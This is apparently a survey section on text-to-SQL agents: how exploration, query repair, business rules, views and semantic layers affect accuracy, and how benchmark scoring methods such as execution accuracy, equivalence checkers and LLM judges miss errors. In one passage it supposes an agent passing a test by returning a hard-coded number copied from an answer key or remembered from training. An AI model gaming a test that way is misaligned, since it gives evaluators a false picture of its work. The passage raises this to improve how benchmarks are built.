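In tests, agents made fewer errors when they were designed to explore the database more thoroughly and repair their queries more effectively. They also made fewer errors when given information that the database doesn't contain, such as which orders a company counts as sales. Adding information produced the largest gain on real company questions, 51 points. The company that ran that test had a commercial interest in the result.

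### Agents that return to the database

As described earlier, a fixed pipeline that chooses its tables only once can't recover if it missed one. FlexSQL, the agent from Pham and colleagues, lets the model go back to the database at any point. It starts with the question, any documents that came with it, and a list of the groups into which the database sorts its tables. It has six tools:

- list the tables in a group
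- show a table's columns and types, with a few sample values
- list the distinct values in a column
- search a column for a word and return the matching rows
- run SQL
- run Python with access to the database

The agent then works through these steps:

1. It explores the database and writes several plans in ordinary language, usually eight. It writes them in batches, and the prompt for each batch asks for plans that differ from the earlier ones.
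2. It compares each plan with what it found in the data and revises any plan that, for example, uses a table that doesn't exist.
3. It turns each plan into a program, in SQL or Python, and can test parts of the program along the way.
4. It reviews the output. If the code is at fault, it rewrites the program, up to three times. If the plan is at fault, for example because a join is missing, it returns to planning and can explore again.
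5. It groups the programs by their output and picks the most common result. If only Python programs produced that result, it translates one of them into SQL.

When the shop owner asks how much the average customer spent in March, one plan might divide total spending by the number of customers who ordered that month, and another by all four customers. The vote picks the more common answer, which may not be the one the owner meant.

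Pham and colleagues removed the agent's parts one at a time and reran it on the 135 SQLite questions in Spider 2.0 to see which parts matter. The scores below are majority@8, the share of questions on which the most common of eight answers was right.

| Version of FlexSQL | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.44% | 54.07% |
| No Python | 52.59% | 42.22% |
| No instruction to vary the plans | 55.56% | 49.63% |
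| No repair and no return to planning | 57.04% | 51.85% |
| Repair, but no return to planning | 61.48% | 52.59% |

Python made the largest difference but probably matters less on a data warehouse. With the larger model, 27.6% of the SQLite questions that FlexSQL solved had a correct answer only in Python, compared with 7.1% of the Snowflake questions it solved. Many of the Python programs used the language's text-matching features and analysis libraries, and Snowflake has more built-in functions for such work than SQLite.

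When the larger model was not told to vary its plans, it found the right answer at least once in eight attempts on 83.70% of questions, up from 78.52% with the instruction, but the right answer won the vote less often. Pham and colleagues think that the model tends to settle on one reading of the question, which may be wrong, and that forcing it to vary its plans sometimes makes it overcomplicate a simple question. If so, many of the remaining errors come from misreading the question rather than from writing bad SQL. For the smaller model, both scores fell without the instruction.

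FlexSQL differs from a pipeline mainly in that its agent can return to the planning stage, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Without this feature, the larger model answered four fewer of the 135 questions correctly and the smaller model two fewer, differences small enough that they could be due to chance. But the SQLite databases average only about 14 tables, so the agent had few chances to choose a wrong one. The feature might help more on databases with hundreds of tables, but Pham and colleagues didn't test it separately on those.

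The FlexSQL paper also didn't test FlexSQL without its exploration tools. The closest evidence is its test of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Spider 2.0-Snow. With only a tool for running queries, Claude Code answered 57.7% of the questions correctly. With FlexSQL's tools and instructions for exploring, it answered 66.0%, or about 45 more of the 544 questions. The average time per question rose from 216.5 to 288.5 seconds. Claude Code with only the query tool could already explore by writing its own queries, so the gain came from more convenient tools, the instructions, or both.

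Agents can also explore too much. *Sophrosyne* (2026) describes agents that take many steps exploring tables that turn out to be irrelevant. Short instructions steering them away from such tables reduced this exploration by a factor of up to 4.6 and raised accuracy by up to about 4 points. However, it is hard to work out in advance which tables to warn the agent about.

### Repairing rejected queries

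ReFoRCE, which Deng and colleagues built partly on the ideas in Spider-Agent, keeps more of the pipeline structure. It shortens the schema, explores the columns as described earlier, and writes several candidate queries. According to Dave and colleagues, it runs these in an isolated environment and has a model repair those that fail. The repair depends on the error. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026) lists separate error classes for missing columns, ambiguous columns and bad syntax, with remedies such as rewriting the query as a series of CTEs or rechecking a column's contents. ReFoRCE stops revising a query when the output no longer changes, it runs out of attempts, or the query keeps failing, and then takes a vote among the candidates.

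*APEX-SQL* (2026) has the agent do more work before it writes the final query. The agent writes a logical plan, identifies what it is unsure about, and runs small queries to find out. For the shop's sessions, it might check whether dates are stored in the form 20260302 before filtering on them. If a test query returns a large result, the system gives the model a statistical summary, because the full set of rows would fill up the prompt. The agent uses error messages to correct its queries, and after a successful run it checks again that the query fits the question.

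Neither description shows how much the repair step contributes. Varadharajan and colleagues measured this for their own system on the DevRev questions, where the complete system scored 91.7%:

| Change to the system | Points lost | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same retry for every error | 13.2 | Repair rounds per question rose from 1.4 to 3.2 |
| No new tables after a schema error | 8.5 | Loss of 11.4 points on questions about relationships |
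| No automatic checks before running | 5.9 | Database runs per question rose from 1.2 to 2.8 |

The complete system sorts errors into more than 15 classes and gives the model a specific instruction for each. For example, if a query misuses LATERAL when flattening a list, the model gets an instruction about LATERAL. The prompt also includes every earlier failed attempt, so that the model doesn't repeat one. The simpler version passes on only the error message, without the classes, the instructions or the full history, so it isn't clear which of them matters most.

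Fetching more tables fixes errors that rewriting the query can't. Suppose an agent has seen only the shop's orders table and writes a query that uses page_views. The database returns an error saying the column doesn't exist. Trying again with the same table will also fail, but fetching the sessions table, which contains the column, solves the problem. The loss of 8.5 points suggests that the system's first choice of tables was incomplete on at least one question in 12.

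The figure for automatic checks is less reliable, because a query has to pass those same checks to count as correct. Without the checks, the system may lose points even when its query returns the right answer. The increase in database runs doesn't depend on this scoring rule, so it is better evidence that the checks are useful.

Error classes and new tables help only after something has visibly gone wrong. The system also has a language model look for joins and flattened lists that repeat rows, but Varadharajan and colleagues didn't measure how much this check helps. Removing information about the tables caused their largest loss, the 15.0 points mentioned earlier.

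### Rules that are not in the database

Some errors remain no matter how well the agent explores the database. *Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026) gives an example from Sikaria's employer. The question was how much the open deals influenced by a conference were worth in total. The database recorded who registered, who attended, which customer accounts they belonged to, and which deals those accounts had. An agent that saw only the table definitions returned 4.4 times the correct value.

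The marketing team follows three rules for this question: it counts each account once, no matter how many of its people came, only deals that began after the conference, and only people who attended. The agent could have avoided counting accounts more than once by writing its joins carefully. But it couldn't have learned from the tables that the company ignores people who registered but didn't attend.

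Suppose Ana works at the shop and the owner doesn't count staff purchases as sales. March sales are then 60, not 100. A company can give an agent rules like this in several forms.

- A column description might explain that amount is the value of an order including tax. This helps the agent choose the right column but doesn't mention staff.
- A past query that adds up amount with the condition customer_id <> 1 contains the rule, though not the reason for it.
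- A view is a stored query that people can use like a table. It can join the tables and leave out Ana's orders in advance.
- A semantic layer defines "sales" once, and a program translates the definition into SQL whenever someone asks for it.

The view could look like this:

```sql
CREATE VIEW sales AS
SELECT o.order_date, o.amount, c.country
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON c.customer_id = o.customer_id
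WHERE c.customer_id <> 1;
```

An agent that uses it can answer questions about sales by country without writing a join or knowing about Ana.

### Descriptions and documents

Results with written explanations are mixed. In the first Spider 2.0 tests, agents did much worse on tasks that came with an external document, because they failed to turn its requirements into SQL. These tasks were probably harder anyway, since they needed a special definition or formula, and nobody ran them without the documents to see whether the documents helped or hurt.

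A true description can also fail to help the agent. *Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge* (Agarwal, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchases table with the columns name and brand. The brand column is often empty, while the name always starts with the brand, as in "Nike Air Max". Telling the agent that both columns contain brands doesn't tell it which one to use, whereas a correction can tell it to search the name column for brands.

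TK-Boost, a system by Agarwal and colleagues, produces corrections from an agent's mistakes. It has the agent answer some questions for which the correct SQL is known, compares the agent's queries with the correct ones, and identifies what the agent misunderstood. It stores each correction with the tables, columns and SQL operations to which it applies. When a later draft query matches these, the agent receives the correction and revises the query. Agarwal and colleagues report improvements of up to 16.9% on Spider 2.0 and 13.7% on BIRD. They also found that giving the agent its past attempts directly didn't help in the same way, because the agent repeated its old mistakes.

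### Past queries

Sikaria's team tested an agent with different kinds of added information on 107 questions that the company's staff had asked. The agent had the same query tool and step limit each time, and only the added information changed. A program compared each answer with a number that the team had checked against the company's dashboards.

| Information given to the agent | All 107 questions | 61 questions that need a join |
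|---|---|---|
| Table definitions only | 32% | 11% |
| Documentation, hand-written semantic views or an ontology | At most 44% | At most 18% |
| Metric definitions from past SQL | 83% | 82% |

An ontology here is a formal map of the business's concepts and how they relate. The team's software extracted the metric definitions from queries that analysts had already run, then checked the definitions against the data. Two other setups that used past SQL also did well, and all three scored between 70.1% and 83.2%. The same rules led to 84% correct answers when written as SQL and 75% when written in English, and the whole difference came from questions that need a join. This fits the Spider 2.0 result on documents, since an agent that reads a rule in English still has to translate it into SQL.

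The agent and its tools stayed the same, so the test is good evidence that missing business rules caused most of the errors on these questions. The model mattered less, since an open-weight model that started 8 points behind finished slightly ahead with past SQL.

This result deserves caution because the company built the agent it tested and has customers with the same problem, so it benefits if other companies believe that automatically extracted definitions work better than hand-written ones. In addition, the questions came from dashboards, business reviews and requests to analysts. If the log of past queries includes the queries that first answered them, part of the gain comes from finding old answers, and the agent would do worse on new questions.

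In Anthropic (2026), by contrast, access to raw past queries changed an agent's accuracy by less than one point. The company's data team let the agent search thousands of SQL files from dashboards, data models and analysts' notebooks, and confirmed that it read them before every answer. For about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong, the answer was in those files, but the agent didn't manage to use it.

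The two results could both be right if the form of the information matters more than its presence. Sikaria's best setup gave the agent finished definitions, while Anthropic's agent had to search through files and recognise which old query applied. Anthropic's agent may also have had good documentation already, which would leave less to gain. Examples that weren't chosen to explain the database help even less. In the first Spider 2.0 tests, adding three hand-picked questions with their SQL, in the right dialect, to the prompt raised the score of DAIL-SQL with GPT-4o from 5.68% to 6.76%.

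Anthropic improved its agent's accuracy with short reference documents, which it calls skills. They describe what each table covers, which filters to apply and which mistakes to avoid, and they direct the agent to approved definitions first. Accuracy on the team's own test questions never exceeded 21% without these documents and was above 95% with them. These questions aren't an independent test, because the team fixes the documents when the agent gets a question wrong. Anthropic also sells the model it tested.

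The two companies got opposite results with automatic definitions. Anthropic had a language model write metric definitions from tables and query logs, and these did worse than a smaller set written by people. Sikaria's automatic definitions did far better than hand-written semantic views. Checking the definitions against the data may explain some of the difference, and so may the quality of the hand-written alternatives.

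### Views instead of joins

In *CoeusBI* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the views for a system at the Chinese internet company Baidu. The model first describes what each table is for and how people usually join it to others, then combines the tables into views that cover common topics.

Lian and colleagues tested such views with DIN-SQL, an older text-to-SQL method, using the model DeepSeek-R1. On questions from one part of Baidu's business, the share of queries that needed a join fell from 90.8% to 25.72%, and accuracy rose from 6.03% to 23.49%. Most answers were still wrong after most of the joins were gone, so joins were one cause of the errors but not the main one. On BIRD, whose databases are much smaller, accuracy rose only from 61.67% to 63.40%.

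Besides adding views, the complete CoeusBI system picks one view for each question, selects up to 50 columns from it, and has the model fill in a form with fields such as measures, filters and time range. An ordinary program then turns the form into SQL for the right database system, so the model never has to write in a particular dialect. On 171 questions from Baidu, CoeusBI scored 86.5% with DeepSeek-V3, while MAC-SQL, an older multi-agent method, scored 59.1% with the same model. CoeusBI also received Baidu's business terms, which may account for some of the lead. Database administrators could mark an answer as correct even when it differed from the gold result.

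When Lian and colleagues had CoeusBI keep only 10 columns instead of 50, its score on Baidu's questions fell from 86.5% to 67.8%, so missing columns did more harm than extra ones. On BIRD, removing both the views and the search for columns reduced accuracy from 71.4% to 23.7%, a much larger difference than views made with DIN-SQL. CoeusBI depends on views because its form has no field for joins, so without views it can hardly answer any question that needs more than one table. The 48-point drop therefore doesn't show how much other agents would gain from views.

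### Semantic layers

A semantic layer goes further than a view because it names and defines the quantities that people ask about. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026) describes the one in QUVI, the agent that scored 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow. For every table, the layer lists the columns people might group or filter by and the quantities they might add up. Each entry has a description for the model and an SQL expression for the database. A separate file defines how the tables join.

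The agent asks for data in a short structured form. If the shop had such a layer, a request for March sales by country would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "metrics": ["sales"],
  "filters": ["order_date >= '2026-03-01'",
              "order_date < '2026-04-01'"],
  "group_by": ["country"]
}
```

A program looks up "sales" and "country", adds the join between orders and customers, and returns the finished SQL with the first five rows of its result. The agent doesn't have to guess which columns match or remember to leave out Ana.

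The form can't express every query, so the agent copies the table names, column expressions and joins from these results into a longer query that it writes itself. In doing so, it can make the same mistakes as any other agent. Kim and colleagues found errors in complex time periods, rounding and ranking. Other failures occurred because the layer lacked a column or a join.

They didn't run the same agent without the semantic layer, so their score doesn't show how much the layer contributed. In the tests by Khoeurn and colleagues described earlier, QUVI did much better on BigQuery when a simple lookup of tables and columns replaced the program that writes the SQL. The information in the layer may therefore be more useful than the program's translation into SQL. Kim and colleagues also warn that people who improve a layer while testing it on a benchmark can end up writing the expected answers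 into its descriptions. Two of the three researchers work for the company that makes QUVI.

A small test by dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, comes closer to a controlled comparison. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) ran 11 questions about an insurance database 20 times each. They then had a language model add three tables, each combining several existing ones, and ran the questions again.

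| Model and method | Original tables | With three added tables |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing SQL | 64.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, semantic layer | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, writing SQL | 64.5% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, semantic layer | 72.7% | 100.0% |

Adding simpler tables raised every score by 20 to 27 points, including the scores of models that wrote their own SQL. The semantic layer, which dbt Labs sells, added only 8 to 16 points when the tables stayed the same. The model designed the added tables for the same 11 questions, though, so they would probably help less with others.

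With the original tables, the layer couldn't answer three of the questions because they needed too many joins. Ganz and Perigaud say that the layer returns an error message in such cases, which is a real advantage. Their claim that it never silently returns wrong data is too strong, because a model can choose the wrong metric or filter, and the layer will then translate the mistake into valid SQL. In a preliminary trial, Claude Opus 4.6 failed about one in eight runs on questions that the layer covered.

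### What the remedies cost to maintain

A company that improves only the agent has little to maintain, but it spends time and model usage on each question. Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) estimate in *LuthorSQL* that a Claude Opus 5.5 agent answering 10,000 questions a day would cost over $70,000 a year. They cut the cost by a third at the same accuracy by having a small local model answer about half the questions. New error classes occasionally have to be added, and Varadharajan and colleagues keep theirs in a configuration file so that nobody has to change the program.

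Business information takes more work to supply. Sikaria's team spent about 160 hours on the hand-built setups, which scored near the bottom. Extracting definitions from past SQL was much faster, but it requires a log of good queries, which a new company or department won't have.

Lian and colleagues compared analysts with language models at writing views for one small BIRD database. Three analysts needed about eight hours, while the models took between 29 and 116 seconds. Averaged over three models that used the views, accuracy was 78.1% with the analysts' views, 80.4% with the best automatic views and 75.7% with none. These differences are small, but the best automatic views were at least no worse than the analysts'.

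People still have to maintain automatic views. CoeusBI monitors the database for changes and updates the affected views. It can process 95.3% of Baidu's questions by itself, though this figure doesn't measure how many of the answers are right. Experts handle the rest, and CoeusBI uses their queries in later updates. They also add definitions for quantities that the model often gets wrong, such as daily active users, where it might count the same person more than once.

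Anthropic found that its agent's accuracy fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month because the reference documents weren't updated as the tables changed. The team now stores the documents alongside the code that builds the tables, and an automatic check flags any change to a reporting table that doesn't include a change to the documents. About 90% of changes to the data models now include an edit to a document. Making the documents longer didn't always help, and three rounds of additions in a row lowered accuracy.

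An outdated definition can be harder to notice than a missing one. If Ana leaves the shop and later comes back as an ordinary customer, the view will still leave out her orders. Every query that uses it will run without an error, and the sales total will be too low.

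## How is an answer judged correct, and what does each method miss?

Most benchmarks run the agent's query and the gold query on the same database and compare the results. This is fast and needs no human judgment, but a wrong query can return the gold result by luck (a false pass), and a right query can return something slightly different (a false fail). Stricter methods find more false passes, and more lenient ones avoid more false fails. On BIRD, searching for data on which the two queries return different results lowered the scores of ten systems by 10 to 14 points. But in a sample of those differences, the gold query was wrong more often than the system's.

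### Execution accuracy

For a benchmark with N questions, execution accuracy is

EX = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1(V̂<sub>i</sub> = V<sub>i</sub>)

where V<sub>i</sub> is the gold result for question i and V̂<sub>i</sub> is the result of the agent's query. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't.

Question 985 in BIRD shows how a false pass happens. It asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, in minutes and seconds, and the gold query sorts them as text:

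```sql
ORDER BY T1.time DESC LIMIT 1
```

As long as every lap takes less than ten minutes, sorting the lap times as text gives the same order as sorting them by duration, so the query returns the right driver. Jin and colleagues noticed the mistake when they audited the benchmark, and they added an invented driver, number 1111, with a third lap of 11:00.365. A correct query now returns driver 1111, but one that sorts the times as text still returns the old driver. Colons sort after digits, so 11:00.365 ranks below even a one-minute lap.

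Before the audit, any agent that made the same mistake as the annotators passed. Jin and colleagues report that one agent's answer to this question changed from correct to incorrect after the audit, although they had also reworded the question, which may have contributed. Of the 100 questions they checked for this purpose, six needed changes to the data because wrong queries would otherwise have passed.

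False fails often occur because the agent's columns differ from those in the gold result. Suppose the shop's owner asks which country's customers spent the most in March. The gold result is "Canada", and the agent returns "Canada, 60". The owner would probably welcome the extra number, but the agent scores 0 because a row with two values doesn't equal a row with one.

Row order can have the same effect. If the owner wants customers sorted by their number of orders, Ben comes first with two, and Ana and Chloe tie with one each. A row-by-row comparison accepts only the order of Ana and Chloe that the gold query produced. Formatting can also matter. In seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions, an answer passes only if the query removes quotation marks from the text, a step the questions don't mention.

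### One name, several rules

The formula doesn't define a match, and benchmarks define it differently. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, describe software from IBM that implements several definitions side by side. Suppose the gold query lists the customers who ordered in March, sorted by name, and returns Ana and Ben. Going by the toolkit's descriptions, three of its rules would score other results as follows:

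| Agent's result | Exact match | Extra or missing columns allowed | BIRD's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, with their countries | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Ben, Ana | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ana, Ben, Ben | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No rows, when the gold result is also empty | Pass | Fail | Pass |

BIRD treats two results as matching if every row in each one appears in the other, regardless of order or repetition. It therefore misses duplicate rows in a list. For example, if a question asks which customers ordered in March and Ben ordered twice, a careless join returns "Ana, Ben, Ben" instead of "Ana, Ben", and BIRD marks it correct. It would catch the same mistake if the question asked how many customers ordered, because the agent would return 3 instead of 2.

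Comparing an agent's result with the gold result can miss a broken filter when the gold result is empty. For example, an agent that writes a date in the wrong format gets no rows, so it passes. Lei and colleagues avoided this in Spider 2.0 by requiring every gold query to return a non-empty result.

The lenient rule allows missing columns, so an agent can pass by returning only names when the owner asked for names and totals. The toolkit can also use an LLM judge, which gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, but it skips the judge to save money when the lenient rule has already found a match. To test filters and joins separately from the choice of columns, the toolkit can replace the agent's SELECT clause with the one from the gold query.

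Scoring methods also differ in how they treat queries that fail to run. The toolkit counts them as wrong, whereas Mishra and colleagues left them out of the ESQ-Bench scores given earlier. Two papers that both report "execution accuracy" can therefore give the same agent quite different scores.

### Essential columns and several right answers

Spider 2.0 checks only whether the gold columns are present:

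1(v, v̂) = 1 if every column v<sub>i</sub> of the gold result v is in v̂

An answer can include extra columns and still pass. For each question, the annotators can also choose which gold columns count and whether row order matters. For a question about how seven large technology stocks have performed since the start of the year, the script checks only the ticker symbols and the percentage changes. Lei and colleagues say this greatly reduces false fails without adding false passes.

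The formula can still pass some unsatisfactory answers. An agent that isn't sure whether the shop keeps its books in UTC or Toronto time could return both March totals, 100 and 150, in two columns. The answer would pass whichever total was right, but the owner still wouldn't know which to use. The formula also checks each column separately. If a script ignores row order as well, a result that gives 40 for Canada and 60 for Spain could pass even if the correct values are the reverse, because each column still contains the right values.

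A benchmark can also reduce false fails by accepting several gold results. For average March spending per customer, it could accept both 50, the average among those who ordered, and 25, the average among all four customers. IBM's toolkit compares the agent's query with every gold query and keeps the best score, and Spider 2.0 also allows several gold results per question. This method covers only the interpretations of a question that the annotators thought of.

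Pham and colleagues also report a stricter measure for FlexSQL, called micro accuracy. An agent that finds one of N accepted answers gets 1/N of a point, so an answer of 50 would earn half a point in the example. With gpt-oss-120b on Spider 2.0-Snow, FlexSQL's micro accuracy was 44.07%, while 55.15% of its single attempts matched an accepted answer. Micro accuracy is meant to measure how well an agent covers the possible readings of a question, so it is a weaker guide to whether a user would get an acceptable answer.

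Some researchers give partial credit when a query's result is partly correct. *BAPPA* (2025) uses Soft-F1, which combines precision and recall by comparing the contents of the query's result with those of the reference result. A list with three of four customers and no wrong ones would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, for a score of 0.86. The score helps developers see progress, but a high-scoring answer can still omit the customer the user needed.

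### Did the agent query the data?

A matching result doesn't show where the answer came from. If the owner asks how much Canadian customers spent in March, an agent could submit this:

```sql
SELECT 60 AS total;
```

The query returns a hard-coded number without reading any table, but it passes because the number matches the gold result. The agent might have copied the number from the output of an earlier query, remembered it from training on a public dataset, or found it in a published answer key. Even if the agent calculated it from the data, the query would be useless after the next order because the number wouldn't update.

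Some tests don't require a final query. In the original setting of Spider 2.0, about a quarter of the tasks ask for text or a number, and a script checks whether the agent's output contains the gold answer. Lei and colleagues argue that models can't easily exploit their scoring because the gold values result from long calculations. This makes the values hard to guess, but an agent could still copy them.

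A benchmark can check whether the query reads the relevant tables, or run it again after changing the data. If Ben places another order in March, the correct total is no longer 60, so a query that always returns 60 fails.

### Comparing the SQL

The oldest alternative is to compare the text of the two queries. Exact match requires the text to be identical apart from small differences such as spacing. Component match compares parts such as SELECT and WHERE separately. Tree matching parses both queries and compares their structure.

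Methods that compare the SQL itself with a reference query don't depend on the test data, so they would distinguish a query that sorts lap times as text from one that sorts them as numbers. They would also reject a query that just returns a constant. But they can reject correct queries too, because SQL offers many ways to write the same request. For example, a query can find the customers who never ordered with NOT EXISTS or a left outer join, and both are equally correct.

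Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, had experts judge queries that text-to-SQL systems had written for Spider 1.0 and BIRD, and kept 585 on which two experts agreed. Their published scores imply that the experts accepted 426 of these queries and that exact match rejected 422 of those. Tree matching rejected 377. Such methods are still useful for showing how two queries differ.

### Several test databases

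Test-suite accuracy, a method from 2020, runs both queries on several databases and requires the results to match on all of them. The added row in question 985 serves the same purpose on a small scale.

The extra databases help only if they contain the right kind of data. *SQLoom* (2026) describes a program that builds a database to separate two given queries:

1. It copies some rows from the tables that the queries use and follows the foreign keys so that the links stay intact.
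2. It changes the copy. It duplicates rows under new primary keys, shifts values near the limits in the queries, and adds rows on the "many" side of one-to-many links, such as a second order for a customer who had one.
3. It keeps the new database if it obeys the original's rules on keys and types and the two queries return different results.

These changes target several mistakes described in earlier sections. A second order for one customer exposes a query that counts rows instead of customers, and a second product in a session would expose the same mistake in a query that flattens a list. An order at 16:40 on the last day of a date range would expose a filter that stops at midnight at the start of that day.

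The method catches a difference between an answer and the gold query only if their results differ on at least one test database. It also treats the gold query as correct, so a mistake there can make additional correct answers fail. Some of Spider 2.0's company-scale databases hold terabytes, so testers using this method would have to work with small copies.

### Searching for a counterexample

Instead of preparing test databases in advance, an equivalence checker searches for one on which the two queries differ. He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*, do this with a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Take two queries for large orders:

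```sql
SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE amount > 40;
SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE amount >= 40;
```

The checker creates an orders table with a fixed number of rows and unknown values. It encodes the database's rules, such as that no two orders share an ID, and expresses each query's output in terms of the unknown values. A solver then searches for values that obey the rules but make the outputs differ. Here it would find a single order with an amount of 40. If no such values exist, the queries are equivalent for all tables up to that size.

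VeriEQL settled 77% of 24,455 pairs of queries, while the best earlier tool of this kind settled less than 2%. However, a guarantee for small tables doesn't extend to larger ones. For example, a query for the top 10 customers and one for the top 20 return the same rows from any table with five rows or fewer. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) makes the same point about finite tests in general.

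*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) extended VeriEQL to handle text, dates and type conversions. The researchers applied it to ten systems' answers to 1,533 BIRD questions, searching for counterexamples with up to five rows per table. The search covered only queries that had already passed BIRD's test, so it could lower a score but not raise it. A counterexample counted only if the two queries also gave different results when run on it in SQLite. The researchers then tried every counterexample on the other systems' queries for the same question.

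| System | Score and rank with BIRD's test | Score and rank after the search |
|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL-32B | 71.3% (1st) | 57.8% (4th) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2nd) | 59.1% (1st) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3rd) | 55.0% (6th) |
| SLM-SQL | 63.4% (10th) | 51.0% (10th) |

In one counterexample, the question is how many male patients were tested between 1995 and 1997, had Behçet's disease and weren't admitted to hospital. The gold query counts examinations, while the system's query counts distinct patients. Both return 2 on BIRD's data, but the results would differ if a patient had two examinations.

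In that example, the gold query is the more doubtful of the two. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the CSC-SQL-32B queries for which they had found a counterexample. The system's query was wrong in 26% of the cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the gold query was at fault in the remaining 64%. If the sample is typical, about 54 of the system's 207 rejected queries were wrong, which would lower its score by about 3.5 points instead of 13.5. The search shows that BIRD's test misses many differences between queries, but the lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

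The checker usually found a counterexample within four seconds, but it can't yet process all queries. It could process 94% to 97% of the passing BIRD queries, but only 51% of GPT-5's passing queries on Spider 2.0's SQLite questions, often because it doesn't support window functions, which calculate values such as ranks and running totals. It supports numbers, text and dates, but not lists or records, so it can't check a query that flattens a nested column.

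### LLM judges

An LLM judge assesses whether a query is correct using the question and often the gold query and some of the results. It can accept an extra column or another interpretation of the question, which a fixed rule can do only if someone planned for it.

Researchers usually measure a judge's agreement with human experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

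Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the judge and the experts agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Pei and colleagues compared several methods on their 585 queries, using OpenAI's o3 for the LLM judges. LLM-SQL-Solver prompts the model to judge whether the generated query is equivalent to the gold query. FLEX prompts it to judge whether the generated query answers the question adequately, with the gold query as a reference. ROSE, their own method, uses two model calls. The first judges the generated query without seeing the gold query. The second uses the gold query to challenge that judgment, but may find that the gold query is wrong. The counts below are calculated from their published accuracy and F1 scores.

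| Method | Kappa | Right queries rejected (of 426) | Wrong queries accepted (of 159) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the SQL | 0.01 | 422 | 0 |
| Execution accuracy | 0.26 | 255 | 3 |
| LLM-SQL-Solver | 0.12 | 339 | 0 |
| FLEX | 0.57 | 119 | 4 |
| ROSE without the gold query | 0.61 | 26 | 59 |
| ROSE | 0.80 | 39 | 9 |

Nearly all of execution accuracy's mistakes in this sample were correct queries marked wrong. But the sample exaggerates the problem, because it must contain unusually many disputed cases. Only 30% of its queries passed execution accuracy, while the BIRD systems that wrote many of them score between 51% and 72% on a standard subset of that benchmark.

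The judge that wasn't given the gold query accepted 37% of the wrong queries. DevRev's judge, described earlier, also worked without a gold result. ROSE was much better at catching errors when it had a gold query, even an unreliable one.

The choice of method can reverse a ranking. On the BIRD subset, GPT-5 scored 55.7% by execution accuracy and 88.9% by ROSE. CSC-SQL-32B, a model trained specifically for text-to-SQL, scored 71.5% and 78.3%. Pei and colleagues think this kind of training teaches a model the benchmark's conventions, such as which columns to return. o3 may also be too lenient towards GPT-5, another OpenAI model.

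Other studies report very different levels of agreement. In *AgentNLQ* (2026), a GPT-4o judge agreed with people more than 97% of the time, but it had the gold result and mostly had to check whether the output contained it. *LLM-SQL-Solver* (2023) reports 76% to 90% agreement on Spider 1.0, but with execution accuracy rather than with people.

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examined a GPT-4o-mini judge that a company was already using. The data was one 43-column table of telecom customers. On a random sample of 200 questions, the judge's kappa was 0.42. On 234 questions drawn mainly from queries it had flagged as wrong, kappa was only 0.04, and the judge had rejected 77% of the correct queries in this sample.

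Most of these rejections involved one column, whose valid codes are A, B, C, D, E and z. When the results included E or z, the judge treated only A to D as real grades and rejected the query. Hiding the results from the judge raised kappa to 0.37, but the judge then accepted 60% of the wrong queries, up from 14%.

Better models raised agreement far more than better prompts did. On the random sample, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a kappa of 0.93 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B reached 0.94, at about 1/300 of the cost per call. Both scored about 0.7 on the disputed questions. Adding the weak judge to a stronger one lowered agreement. Three strong judges reached 0.79 when they decided only unanimous cases and left the other 10% to people. These results come from a single table without joins or nested columns, so a judge could do much worse on a warehouse where it has to know which of several similar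 tables to use.

### Which methods catch which errors

The table applies these findings to the three sources of difficulty in large databases. It assumes that the gold query is correct.

| Method | Size: wrong table or column | Nesting: repeated rows | Data types: wrong format, unit or boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the SQL | Catches it, but also rejects most right queries | Same | Same |
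| Execution accuracy | Catches it unless the values happen to match | Catches wrong totals if some list has several items; BIRD's rule misses repeated rows in a list | Catches it only if the data contains a revealing value, such as an 11-minute lap |
| Essential columns only | Can miss a wrong column next to the right one | Catches wrong totals if some list has several items | Same as execution accuracy |
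| Several accepted answers | Avoids false fails when two tables are equally valid | Little effect | Avoids false fails for listed alternatives, such as two time zones |
| Several test databases | Catches more chance matches | Catches it if a test adds items to the lists | Catches it if a test includes boundary values and unusual formats |
| Equivalence checking | Catches it for supported queries; untested on very large schemas | Catches repeated rows from ordinary joins, but can't read nested columns | Handles many text and date conversions |
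| LLM judge | Needs to see the right part of the schema | May notice it in the SQL, but a few sample rows may not show it | Can catch it, but may invent rules about valid codes |

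## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

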